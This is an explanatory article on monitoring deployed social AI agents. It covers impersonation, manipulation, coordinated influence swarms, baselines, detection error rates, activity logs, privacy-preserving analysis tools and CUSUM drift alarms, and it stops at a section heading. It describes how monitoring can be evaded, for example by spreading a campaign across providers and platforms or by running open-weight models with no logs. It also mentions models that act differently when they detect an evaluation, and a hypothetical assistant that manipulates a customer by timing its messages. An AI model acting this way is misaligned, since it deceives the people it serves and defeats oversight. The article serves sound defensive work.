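# Monitoring social AI agents after deployment: anomaly detection, early warning, impersonation and manipulation

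## What social AI agents are and what can go wrong after release

A social AI agent is an AI system that converses, posts or negotiates with people or other agents over time and has some freedom to choose its next action. Examples include a customer-service program that follows a complaint over several days and a forum account run by a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce fitting replies, using a page of instructions. Companies usually test such systems before release, but people then confide in them, try to trick them and use them in ways the testers didn't anticipate. Some agents are also built to deceive. Monitoring after deployment means measuring what agents do and what results from it.

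Researchers disagree about what makes a program an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent products and includes only those with four properties: autonomy (working with little human oversight), goal complexity (breaking a broad aim into steps), environmental interaction (changing things through tools, not just conversing) and generality (coping with vague instructions and new tasks). A social agent need not have all four. A companion chatbot, designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship, may have no tools and so lack environmental interaction, but a monitor still has to watch its conversation.

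### Four sorts of agent

DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, classifies synthetic characters on social media by who controls them: avatars that a known person openly runs, AI influencers whose controller may stay hidden, and autonomous agents. But it is hard to tell from outside who controls a character, so for monitoring it is more useful to ask what the other party to the conversation knows and whether that party is a person.

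*Disclosed assistants and companions* present themselves as AI. Users know they are not talking to a human, but they may misjudge what the AI can do or grow too attached to it.

*Agents that speak for a named user* answer mail, negotiate prices or join group chats. Their authority can be in doubt because the user may never have approved a message sent under their name. Other people in a group chat also have an interest in how the agent is used. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), an analysis of personalised agents in group chats, distinguishes consent to an agent's presence from consent to its processing of everybody's messages, and argues that existing consent frameworks merge the two.

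*Undisclosed personas* have a name, a picture and a posting history, and pass for human. They may differ from disclosed assistants only in a setting. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure for 21 of the 30 products they studied, and the makers of business platforms generally leave it to the customer to tell people they are talking to an AI. The researchers relied on public documents and did not test the products, so some of the 21 may well disclose by default in practice.

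*Agents that mainly talk to other agents* can meet publicly on Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened in January 2026 and that Meta bought in March. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments there from roughly 185,000 active agents. *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?* (2026) observes anecdotally that these agents differ in their prompts, their operators' aims and their posting histories.

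An agent can change from one type to another within hours. For example, a program that answers email for a named user becomes an undisclosed persona as soon as it opens a second account under an invented name.

### The path of one message

Suppose a user asks an AI agent a question on a social network. The network, which is the platform in this case, stores the question with the time and the sender's account, and passes it to software belonging to the operator, the person or organisation that set up the agent. That software adds material the user never sees, such as standing instructions and notes from earlier conversations, and sends everything to the model provider, the company that trains the model and serves it to others. The provider returns text, which the operator's software may post, change or discard. Whatever it posts appears on the platform under the agent's name.

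The record of this exchange is split among the user, the platform, the operator and the provider. The user has the conversation and knows what she did next, for example whether she moved her savings, which the others may never learn. The platform has the account's activity on its own service and can compare it with other accounts, but it does not have the instructions. The operator has the instructions, the notes and the discarded drafts if it keeps logs. The provider can have instructions and replies from many operators, but often does not know where a text appeared or how anyone reacted to it. If the operator runs an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on its own machine, there is no provider, and its part of the record does not exist.

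Moltbook is a working example of this split. According to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), a Brazilian magazine's analysis of the site, a human first directs the agent to a file of instructions on how to register and take part. A language model can then write a post on the operator's own computer or server, and Moltbook receives only the finished title, the text and the name of a community. The site's documentation recommends that agents return every 30 minutes, so an account can stay active without a human command for each action, while the operator still sets its aims and subjects. On 1 October 2026 the platform reported 2.92 million registered agents and had linked 214,000 of them, or 7.3%, to a verified human. For the rest, outsiders have little information for identifying who is behind a post.

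Model providers could in principle fill some of the gaps, because nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. However, *Clio* (2024), which describes Anthropic's tool for studying how people use Claude without exposing individual conversations, left business customers out of its published results. That excluded everyone who reaches the model through the programming interface, the obvious route for an operator building an agent.

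### Three harms that look harmless one message at a time

*Impersonation* means that an agent passes itself off as a human, as a particular person or organisation, or as another agent. For example, the treasurer of a tennis club might get a note in the chairman's name: "Are you still at your desk? I'd like to settle the court repairs before the weekend." The real chairman could have written the same note. Only the sender's name is false, and analysing the text cannot reveal that. Writing style doesn't help much either. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) describes an experiment that placed undisclosed AI participants among people, with supportive or contrarian personas built from fairly simple prompts. It also cites evidence that people judge humanness by shallow language cues, which are often weak evidence of AI authorship.

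*Manipulation* is influencing a decision by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by giving them honest reasons. For example, a shopping assistant that is openly an AI might have records showing that one customer buys more when she is anxious. It asks how she slept. Two days later it mentions that stock is low, and late one evening it reminds her that an offer ends at midnight. All of this may be true, and a reviewer who read any one message would see only a courteous reminder. The assistant manipulates her by timing its messages to her bad evenings, and a reviewer would need to compare weeks of her conversations to notice. Experiments are needed to measure how much such messages affect decisions.

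*Coordinated influence*, usually called coordinated inauthentic behaviour, comes from accounts that pretend to be independent while acting on a common plan. For example, in the month before a town council votes on a car park, forty accounts in the local group might complain about parking, one as a nurse on night shifts, another as a baker with deliveries. Any resident could have posted one of these complaints, but a single operator wrote all forty, and only a comparison across accounts can reveal that. Older networks of automated accounts could be recognised because they repeated one script. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* describes swarms, groups of AI-run accounts that pursue a shared goal under many distinct personas and adapt to responses. In January 2026, UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* still described full-scale swarms as theoretical.

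The same difficulty arises outside conversation. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the page or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Anthropic explains that standard monitoring uses classifiers (programs that sort items into classes) trained to detect individually harmful interactions. Such a classifier would miss the click farm because each click looks harmless on its own.

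Dividing monitoring among teams in a company can make this worse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a risk taxonomy that lists large-scale influence campaigns, impersonation for financial gain and the exploitation of users' trust separately. If a company assigns one team to each entry and an operator combines all three, each team may see too little of the activity to act on it.

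### What tests before release miss

The fullest survey of the problem so far is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* by Rao, Keller and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as report AI 800-4. It gives several reasons why tests before release fall short. Testers mostly work in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs from one run to the next. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests than after release.

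*Does Safety Molt?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) observes that safety evaluations mostly examine models in isolation, while deployed agents increasingly work alongside other agents in lasting social settings. With undisclosed personas, much of the harm comes from the operator, who supplies the instructions and purpose after testing is over. A tester who gave a model the tennis-club note would have seen only a polite message about court repairs.

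The NIST team began with 23 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for federal agencies (33 attendees), one for invited outside experts (26) and one for the institute's AI Consortium (157). These figures add up to 216, but the methods appendix gives a total of over 250, and the acknowledgements mention about 200 outside experts. The reading list grew to 87 papers and closed in June 2025, seven months before Moltbook opened. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements into themes. The result is a well-organised account of what practitioners find difficult. It includes no trial of any monitoring method, so it is not evidence that a particular method works.

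Rao and colleagues identified six categories of monitoring. Their definitions do not mention impersonation or influence campaigns, so the last column below is an inference from those definitions and the difficulties the team collected under each category.

| Category | Question | Reach into social harms |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Slight. An agent that someone built to deceive works as intended when it deceives. |
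| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | None directly, though scattered logs hamper any later inquiry. |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and of high quality? | Strong for manipulation and for undisclosed AI. |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Strong for impersonation and for coordinated influence, as forms of misuse. |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Partial. It depends on whether a law or the terms of service forbid the conduct. |
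| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Strong in aim, for harm that spreads thinly over many people. Agreed measures are lacking. |

The categories that matter most here are also poorly developed. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that research has neglected them. Attendees asked how to monitor sycophancy, the tendency of a model to match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. On large-scale impacts, the team repeats a question from earlier work about how an incident report can capture a harm that affects thousands of people but can't be observed in any one of them. The report covers an AI system and the components that interact with it directly, not broader societal indicators. Most of the evidence about the forty parking accounts would be outside that scope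 because it is in the relations between accounts on a platform.

### Baselines, alarms and error rates

A *baseline* is a measured description of how an agent or account normally behaves: how often it posts, at what hours, on which subjects and to whom. An *anomaly* is a departure from the baseline larger than chance would usually produce. An anomaly is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove harm. Meta learned this on 17 October 2026, when its automated security system suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition, an anti-Trump protest group, during nationwide demonstrations.

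According to The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension*, Meta said a Claude tool had triggered the suspension by reading profiles, posts and hashtags at roughly four times the normal rate, in intense bursts that resembled bot traffic. An automated review restored the account about an hour later, and Meta apologised. The company had first blamed unusual rates of posting, sharing or commenting, and it did not say who was operating the tool. The New Republic's *Meta Defends Blocking No Kings’ Instagram in the Middle of Event* reports that the coalition rejected the explanation, saying it had posted only a handful of times in the preceding 24 hours. That reply addresses Meta's first explanation better than the revised one, which was about reading. If the revised explanation is right, Meta detected a real anomaly, and all the damage came from the response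 to it.

*Drift* is a slow change in behaviour, each step of which looks normal. If an assistant grows slightly more flattering every week, a monitor that updates its baseline weekly will miss the change. A fixed baseline also fails, because ordinary behaviour changes too. A monitor that kept Moltbook's viral phase as its baseline would have raised alarms all summer. In Exame's samples, the ten busiest accounts wrote 6% of posts during that phase and 52% between June and September, while the share of posts about the engineering of agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%.

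An *early warning* is a signal that appears before harm occurs or while someone can still limit it. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) lists candidates such as bursts of posting, clusters of new accounts and texts that become similar in meaning. It follows these with a triage stage to decide whether a signal deserves further work, and cautions against treating ordinary controversy as manipulation. Forty complaints about a car park, for example, may each come from a different driver.

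An alarm's usefulness depends on how many of the flagged accounts are agents and how many agents the detector misses. If 10 of 100 accounts are hidden agents and a detector flags 12 accounts, 8 of them correctly, it has raised 4 false alarms and missed 2 agents.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden agents | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Ordinary accounts | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

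*Recall* is the share of true cases that the detector flags (8 of 10, or 80%). *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are true (8 of 12, or 67%). The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that the detector flags (4 of 90, or 4.4%). People often confuse the last two, but a large share of alarms can be false even when the false positive rate is low. Here the rate is 4.4%, and one alarm in three is false.

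The *base rate*, the share of true cases among everything monitored, is 10% in this example. If the same detector, with the same recall and false positive rate, monitored 10,000 accounts of which only 10 were hidden agents, it would still find 8 of them but would also flag about 444 of the 9,990 ordinary accounts. Precision would fall from 67% to under 2%, and a reviewer would have to check about 56 flagged accounts for each hidden agent found. A vendor who quotes recall and a false positive rate without a base rate therefore hasn't told the buyer what share of the alarms will be true.

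## Deciding who can watch and which records to keep

The parties who share the record of an agent's conversations also have different means of stopping the agent. Anyone setting up monitoring has to decide early whose records it will depend on, because records that no one kept can't be recovered later.

### Five observers

Access varies with contracts and settings, so this table describes the usual case.

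| Observer | Sees | Cannot see | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Instructions, replies and requests to use tools that pass through its service | Where a text appeared, who read it, and what other providers' models wrote | The supply of text: it can refuse a request or close a customer's account |
| Operator | Instructions, notes, drafts and tool results, if it keeps logs | What readers thought or did afterwards | The agent itself |
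| Platform | Posts, contacts and log-ins of every account on its own service | Instructions, discarded drafts and activity elsewhere | The agent's access to an audience: it can label, limit or suspend accounts |
| Outside researcher | Public posts on several platforms, plus whatever companies or regulators grant | Usually private messages and raw conversations with a model | Nothing directly, though publishing can prompt others to act |
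| User | Her own conversation and what she did next | Other people's conversations, and sometimes the fact that she is talking to an AI | Her own part in it: she can leave, block or report the agent |

Even the provider has limited knowledge of its customers' agents. When Anthropic studied how agents use tools (functions such as running code or sending a message), it analysed individual tool calls rather than trying to infer how business customers had built their agents. Outside researchers face stricter limits. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, now have access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data.

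Suppose the operator of the forty car-park accounts keeps twenty-five of them on a large social network and opens the other fifteen on the town's own forum. The operator asks model A, from one provider, to invent forty residents, and model B, from another, to write their complaints.

Provider A receives a request for forty short biographies, which a novelist might also make. Provider B receives a few hundred requests to make a point about parking in the voice of a nurse or a baker. It can tell that one customer sent them all, but not that the texts were posted under invented names. The social network can compare its twenty-five accounts, and the forum can compare its fifteen. A researcher can collect the public posts from both places and may find them suspiciously alike, but has no login or payment records to tie them to one operator. A resident reads five or six complaints. The operator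 knows nearly everything except the effect on the vote, but has no reason to report itself.

Any two of the companies could learn much more by comparing records. If model B produced a text at 14:02 and the forum received the same text at 14:03, and this happened for fifteen accounts over a month, coincidence would be unlikely. But the companies would first need a reason to suspect each other's customers and an agreement to share data about them. Rao and colleagues list the lack of such sharing among the difficulties for every kind of monitoring.

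### What an activity record should hold

An activity log records what went into an agent and what came out. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that, unlike human employees, agents can be designed to produce detailed records of their own activity automatically. Each log entry needs at least eight fields to be usable.

| Field | What it later allows |
|---|---|
| Agent | Separating one agent's actions from those of others that share an account or a server |
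| Operator | Finding who is responsible, and which other agents they run |
| Time | Putting events in order, measuring rates, and matching entries with another company's records |
| Recipient | Warning the people affected, and checking whether the agent singled out a certain kind of person |
| Action | Telling a message that the agent sent from one that it only drafted |
| Tool used | Showing whether the agent only talked or also moved money, opened an account or read a file |
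| Model version | Checking whether a change in behaviour began with an update |
| Instructions in force | Deciding whether the agent followed its operator or departed from its orders |

Operators most easily lose the records of an agent's instructions and model version. They edit instructions in place, and a provider may replace a model under the same name, so the log should point to a dated copy of the instructions and to an exact model version.

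Eight fields are too few for agents with memory. The shopping assistant that timed its reminders to a customer's bad evenings relied on notes from earlier conversations, and an investigator with only the outgoing messages would not know it had read them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) treats an incident as a path to a harmful state, so it recommends recording the agent's intermediate reasoning and its whole context, meaning all the text available to the model at the time. It also calls for establishing how much freedom the agent actually had at each stage, since a user may approve every message or let the agent run unattended. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends separate logs for each component, which would let an investigator tell, for example, whether the model invented a false price or took it from a shop's database.

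How long to keep these records is harder to settle. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. *Beyond Predictable Paths* objects that such rules don't specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or tasks that one agent hands to another. Six months may also be too short if an attacker plants false memories gradually. According to the same paper, collecting, storing and versioning so much material efficiently is still an open research problem.

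### Identifiers, real-time monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses activity logs alongside two other measures. It defines "visibility" as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. It mostly covers agents that a company runs and serves to users, which means the company can see their inputs and outputs.

An *agent identifier* shows that an AI agent is involved in an exchange. The designer chooses whether it also shows which agent, which outputs carry it and who can read it. On a request to another company's software, the identifier can be a line in the header. On an image it has to be a watermark, which a hostile user may easily remove. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching an *agent card* that describes the underlying model, the agent's tools and goals, and the people and companies behind it. If victims reported a scam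 and the identifier on the payments had been authenticated, a regulator could match it to the card and ask the company running the agent to shut it down.

*Real-time monitoring* checks behaviour as it happens and can block or pause it. It doesn't require keeping records. A messaging service, for example, can delete an abusive message at once without storing the chat. Real-time checks suit clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on sending out personal data, because the software has to decide immediately. They can also compare behaviour across agents. Many agents raising prices in step may indicate collusion, even though a single agent raising a price is unremarkable. Chan and colleagues propose pausing an action with large consequences until the user confirms it, much as a bank holds a suspicious payment.

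Investigators can use *activity logs* to answer questions that a real-time check cannot, because some harms appear only after the agent responsible has stopped running. A user may also start a new agent with the old one's memory, so an investigator may have to join the two agents' logs and treat them as one.

Chan and colleagues compare the measures by argument and do not test any of them in practice. They do not call for immediate adoption, and they say the more intrusive versions should be reserved for riskier activities.

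All three depend on an intermediary, which the car-park operator can avoid by running an open-weight model on its own machine. Chan and colleagues suggest turning instead to firms that rent out computing power, which could notice very large deployments and ask for proof that the customer monitors its agents. That would do little about forty accounts posting a few times a day, because they need hardly any computing power.

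Platforms, banks and other services could instead refuse agents that carry no identifier. An agent can get round this by using the ordinary website as a person would, and a service that responds by demanding proof of humanity from everyone burdens all its human users. Refusal could also push people towards a few certified companies, whose own logging may be excessive. Chan and colleagues suggest free, open tools for adding identifiers, modelled on Let's Encrypt, the non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. Such tools would help honest people who run their own agents, but evidence about dishonest operators will mostly have to come from how their accounts behave on a platform.

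### How Clio summarises conversations

When conversations do pass through a provider, it may hold millions of them, far too many for people to read and often too private. *Clio* describes the five steps Anthropic's tool takes to find patterns in them.

1. *Extract attributes.* A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details. A long exchange about a named landlord might become "drafting a letter about a rent dispute". Simple software adds facts such as the number of turns.
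2. *Group.* A second program turns each short description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings lie close together. A standard procedure called k-means then places a chosen number of centres among them, assigns each description to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
3. *Drop small groups.* Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts, since a group of three people could identify them.
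4. *Summarise.* A model writes a title and a short description of each remaining group, again with orders to omit private information.
5. *Audit.* Another model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private details.

Analysts then browse the groups, which are arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones. A run over 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, according to the paper.

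To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages with a known mix of topics. Clio put them in the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit covering 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final descriptions. Clio groups texts by meaning, so it can also connect ones that share no wording. It found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, a spam operation in which no single conversation broke the rules.

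The 94% applies to topics, but a monitor of social agents usually wants to know about conduct. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing the published accuracy for questions about a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state, which the original tests did not cover. If an analyst asks what went wrong in each conversation and offers no way to answer "nothing", the model will find a fault in every one. Its descriptions also tend towards the worst reading, so it may describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and about 3% of conversations do not clearly fit their group's description. An analyst can use these groups to find a kind of manipulation that nobody had thought of, but not to estimate how common it is.

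Clio's design also limits what it can show, so misuse may have occurred even when Clio finds none. It cannot establish what a user intended or what happened after the conversation, and it misses rare cases, however serious. Its developers acknowledge that it may also miss misuse that someone spreads across requests to different models, as the car-park operator did.

### Clio's successors

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and allowed limited outside use. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports a pilot in which teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR each investigated their own questions across about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The teams received only descriptions and counts of conversation groups. Anthropic could not veto their conclusions, but it altered or withheld under 5% of the conversation groups in each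 study, mainly those that described ways around its safeguards.

The researchers could not check answers against real Claude conversations, so they had to test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed the answers to one Oxford question because it suspected that the wording had misled the model. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive, and has not decided how far to extend it.

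The company also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the released data, and they identified none. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and showed that layered protections like these can still leak private facts. They dispute that the audit ruled out such leaks. Anthropic considers the attack possible but impractical.

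*Urania* (2025) describes an alternative that does not rely on a model's skill at leaving things out. It uses *differential privacy*, which limits mathematically how much any one record can affect the result. In the strictest form, if D and D′ are two collections that differ in one record, then for any set of possible results S,

Pr[result from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result from D′ is in S].

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about one record. At ε = 0.1, including a record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. Urania extracts keywords, groups conversations by a method that satisfies the guarantee, and writes summaries from keywords that are common enough to release. In tests, attempts to work out whose conversations were in the data were less successful against Urania than against a simplified version of Clio. Google has since used Urania to analyse real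 requests to make and edit images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) describes this analysis and reports that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to ones made without the guarantee.

Urania keeps any single record from having much effect on its results, which makes it attractive for publishing trends. But this also tends to hide a small campaign that appears in only a few conversations, and Urania cannot give a monitor a list of accounts to examine.

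### The surveillance objection and the replies to it

As people hand their mail, shopping and negotiations to agents, a record of an agent's actions becomes close to a record of its user's life. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and add that agents may be easier to watch than people, because so much agent activity passes through a few companies. A government or a company could abuse this ability to watch. The risk is greater with social agents, because people tell companion chatbots things they have told nobody else, and other members of a group chat may never have agreed to an agent's presence.

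The base rates in the previous section imply that nearly everyone being monitored is innocent, while a determined operator can run an open-weight model at home and leave no log. Monitoring would then mainly collect data on people who do little harm. Once a log exists, a court, a thief or the company's next owner may obtain it, whatever the reason for keeping it.

Defenders of monitoring first argue that they need only aggregate signals. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that employees have no access to raw conversations and that the analysis never concerns an individual. This describes Clio as a research tool. When Anthropic uses it for safety, it leaves out the minimum group sizes and the final audit, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. It also includes some of the business traffic that it keeps out of its publications.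 The company has a good reason to trace accounts, since it cannot suspend the spammers in a group without identifying their accounts. But aggregation then protects people only until the system flags something, and false alarms will expose some innocent people. Even pure aggregates can reveal something sensitive about a small community.

Short retention is a stronger protection because nobody can steal or demand a deleted log. Some cloud companies offer business customers real-time checks with almost no storage; Chan and colleagues cite a Google arrangement that kept logs for 72 hours. But three days of logs would not show what the shopping assistant did over several weeks. Companies can also extend retention later. In August 2025 the Greek news site Liberal.gr, citing TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic was extending retention from 30 days to five years for consumers who did not opt out of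 having their conversations used for training.

The remaining reply is to limit who may use the data and for what. Chan and colleagues would give each party no more detail or records than its task requires, and would release identities only if the party shows a compelling need or an independent adjudicator approves. They also mention data trusts, in which users' representatives decide how the data may be used. Without an outside body like these, the company that wants the data also judges whether it needs them.

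An operator can reduce the conflict by keeping different fields for different periods. It might delete message texts after 30 days unless an alarm has gone off, but keep times, tools, model versions and coded recipients for a year. That would preserve evidence of the shopping assistant's timing, though not of its question about how the customer had slept. The objection about who bears the burden would remain, since none of these replies offers a way to monitor the private operator.

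### Data protection law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. Chan and colleagues observe that this can include agent logs, for instance when an agent has access to personal files. The operator then needs a legal basis and a stated purpose, and may keep only the data needed for that purpose, and only for as long as they are needed. Stricter conditions apply to information about health, which users are likely to share with companion chatbots. Replacing names with codes makes a leak less harmful, but the GDPR still applies to the log as long as someone can reverse the codes.

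Truly anonymous data is exempt. Anthropic's appendix tests for anonymity using three criteria from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators. No combination of attributes can be unique to one person, nobody can be able to match the data with information about the same person held elsewhere, and the data must not support a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual. A group description can meet these criteria, but the eight-field activity record almost certainly cannot, because a time and a recipient are often enough to identify one exchange. An operator should treat its log as personal data from the start, and redact it before sharing it in an incident report, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests.

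### What researchers can obtain from platforms

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders a legal claim to data from very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) distinguishes three routes: authorities can request data under paragraph 1, vetted researchers can request it under paragraph 4, and researchers can get public data in real time under paragraph 12.

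Public data is the natural source for early warning, but *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* reports that in the first year researchers ran into inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data. The detailed rules that the European Commission adopted in July 2025 do not help with these problems because, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes, they cover only non-public data. For that data, they set up an application portal and a mediation procedure.

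To become vetted, researchers must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or the measures against them, and publish their results free of charge (European Commission, 2025). The national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, decides who qualifies. Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells applicants to check first whether public data would be enough (*Vetted Researcher Data Access*). Regulators began assessing applications on 29 October 2025 and had received 49 by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, 2026).

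In the car-park campaign, a vetted researcher could in principle use this route to get non-public data about the twenty-five accounts on the large network, though probably long after the council had voted. The town forum is too small for Article 40 to apply. The article also gives researchers no claim to the two model providers' records unless the Commission has designated one of their services as a very large platform or search engine. Without that designation, researchers depend on programmes such as Anthropic's pilot, which the company can end at any time.

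## Measuring when a known agent departs from its normal behaviour

An operator with an activity log can compare an agent's current behaviour with its past behaviour. For example, a letting agency might use an assistant, openly an AI, to answer enquiries about flats and book viewings. The assistant sometimes needs to ask applicants for personal details, such as a date of birth or salary, and does so an average of twice a day. If it began asking four times a day, each request might still look reasonable, but the agency would want to know about the increase. The methods below assume that everyone already knows the account is an agent, since finding agents that pass for people is a separate problem.

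### Building the baseline

The agency has to choose what to measure, set a baseline from a reference period, score new behaviour against it, and decide when to update it. Six features cover most of what a social agent does.

| Feature | Possible measure | Innocent reason for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Gaps between messages, hours of activity | A new schedule or a server fault |
| Volume | Messages a day | A busy season |
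| Recipients | Share of people the agent has not written to before | A new advertisement |
| Requests for personal data | Number a day, or per 100 conversations | A new legal check on tenants |
| Topics | Share of messages on each subject | A new service |
| Tone | Average score for flattery or urgency | A new model version |

These features respond to different causes. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days on Moltbook. They used archived copies of the platform's instructions to agents to date six changes in those instructions. Posting volume, reply speed and spam shifted when the instructions changed. The agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary persisted, and the researchers attribute both to the underlying models. If the same holds elsewhere, a sudden change of tone is a reason to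 check for a new model version, although new instructions from an operator could also change the tone.

The reference period should cover whole weeks, leave out known faults and be long enough to give a reliable average. If requests arrive independently and average two a day, one week of data could easily give a mean between 1 and 3, while four weeks narrow the range to roughly 1.5 to 2.5. Many agents don't last that long. Of the Moltbook agents with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had gone silent before the end of the 40 days. A monitor can compare such short-lived agents only with similar ones, such as those running on the same instructions.

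To score a day's count, the agency subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how far daily counts typically lie from the mean. For the letting assistant the standard deviation is about 1.4, so a day with seven requests scores (7 − 2) / 1.4, or about 3.5, which is rare. Text must first be converted to numbers. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) repeatedly ask a group of agents the same questions, turn the answers into lists of numbers so that similar answers lie close together, and measure how far the answers have moved. An operator can use this method because it can question its own agent, but the method is not available to someone who can only read a forum.

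### Signals that appear only in aggregate

Suppose the assistant starts telling applicants that another couple is about to sign. One such message may be true. If the same claim turns up in 300 conversations about 40 flats, something is wrong. Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, propose four aggregate signals for changes of this kind:

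- *Output velocity and volume*: the amount or frequency of output departs from its baseline, abruptly or for a long time.
- *Semantic and structural reuse*: very similar stories, arguments or layouts recur in different contexts, as with the imaginary couple.
- *Persistent synthetic personas*: the system keeps up the same role or identity across many interactions.
- *Cross-context propagation*: similar content or behaviour appears on several platforms or in several applications.

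Software would collect these signals over set periods and compare them with a baseline, and human reviewers would interpret them. Skumanich and Kim avoid tracking individual users and rule out automatic penalties. Their framework is conceptual and untested. They give no thresholds or error rates, and they say the indicators' sensitivity and robustness need empirical study.

All four signals also have innocent causes. A letting agency reuses standard wording on purpose, and a company may want its assistant to keep one persona. The signals describe the whole system, so an operator would still need the system's activity log to find the conversations behind them. Cross-context propagation is the hardest to observe because detecting it requires data from several companies that seldom share any.

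### Sudden and slow change

The simplest alarm is a fixed daily limit, which works well for a sudden, large change. If the letting assistant's average jumped from 2 requests a day to 12, a limit of 7 would almost always catch it on the first day. A rise from 2 to 4 is harder to detect, because most daily counts at the new average would also be normal at the old one.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small excesses over many days. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. Each day the monitor calculates

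S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − mean − k)

and raises an alarm when S passes a threshold h. Here x(t) is the day's count and the mean comes from the reference period. The allowance k is the excess that the monitor tolerates each day, and a common choice is half the change it is meant to catch. Quiet days pull S back down, but never below zero, so a long quiet spell can't hide a later rise.

For a rise from 2 to 4, k is 1. Suppose h is 5, S starts at zero, and these are the first six days after the change:

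| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, x | 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| x − 2 − 1 | +1 | 0 | +3 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

S passes 5 on the sixth day, although no single day reached seven. The delay varies between runs of days, so it is more useful to compare averages. The figures below assume that requests arrive independently at a steady rate, so daily counts follow a Poisson distribution.

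| Rule | Average time to a false alarm, mean still 2 | Average delay after a rise to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 7 or more requests in a day | 220 days | 9 days |
| Alarm at 8 or more requests in a day | 910 days | 20 days |
| CUSUM with k = 1 and h = 5 | 410 days | 6 days |

CUSUM detects the change three days sooner than the limit of seven does and raises about half as many false alarms. Raising the limit to eight makes false alarms rarer still but increases the average delay to almost three weeks.

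Because of the allowance k, CUSUM can miss small increases. If the mean rose only to 3, the average daily excess after subtracting k would be zero, and an alarm would depend on a chance run of busy days. A smaller k would catch that change sooner but cause more false alarms. A regular weekly pattern can also cause false alarms, because S climbs through every busy weekday, so the agency should subtract a separate mean for each day of the week. The choice of h for many agents at once depends on base rates and on how many alarms the staff can handle.

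### Timing as evidence on Moltbook

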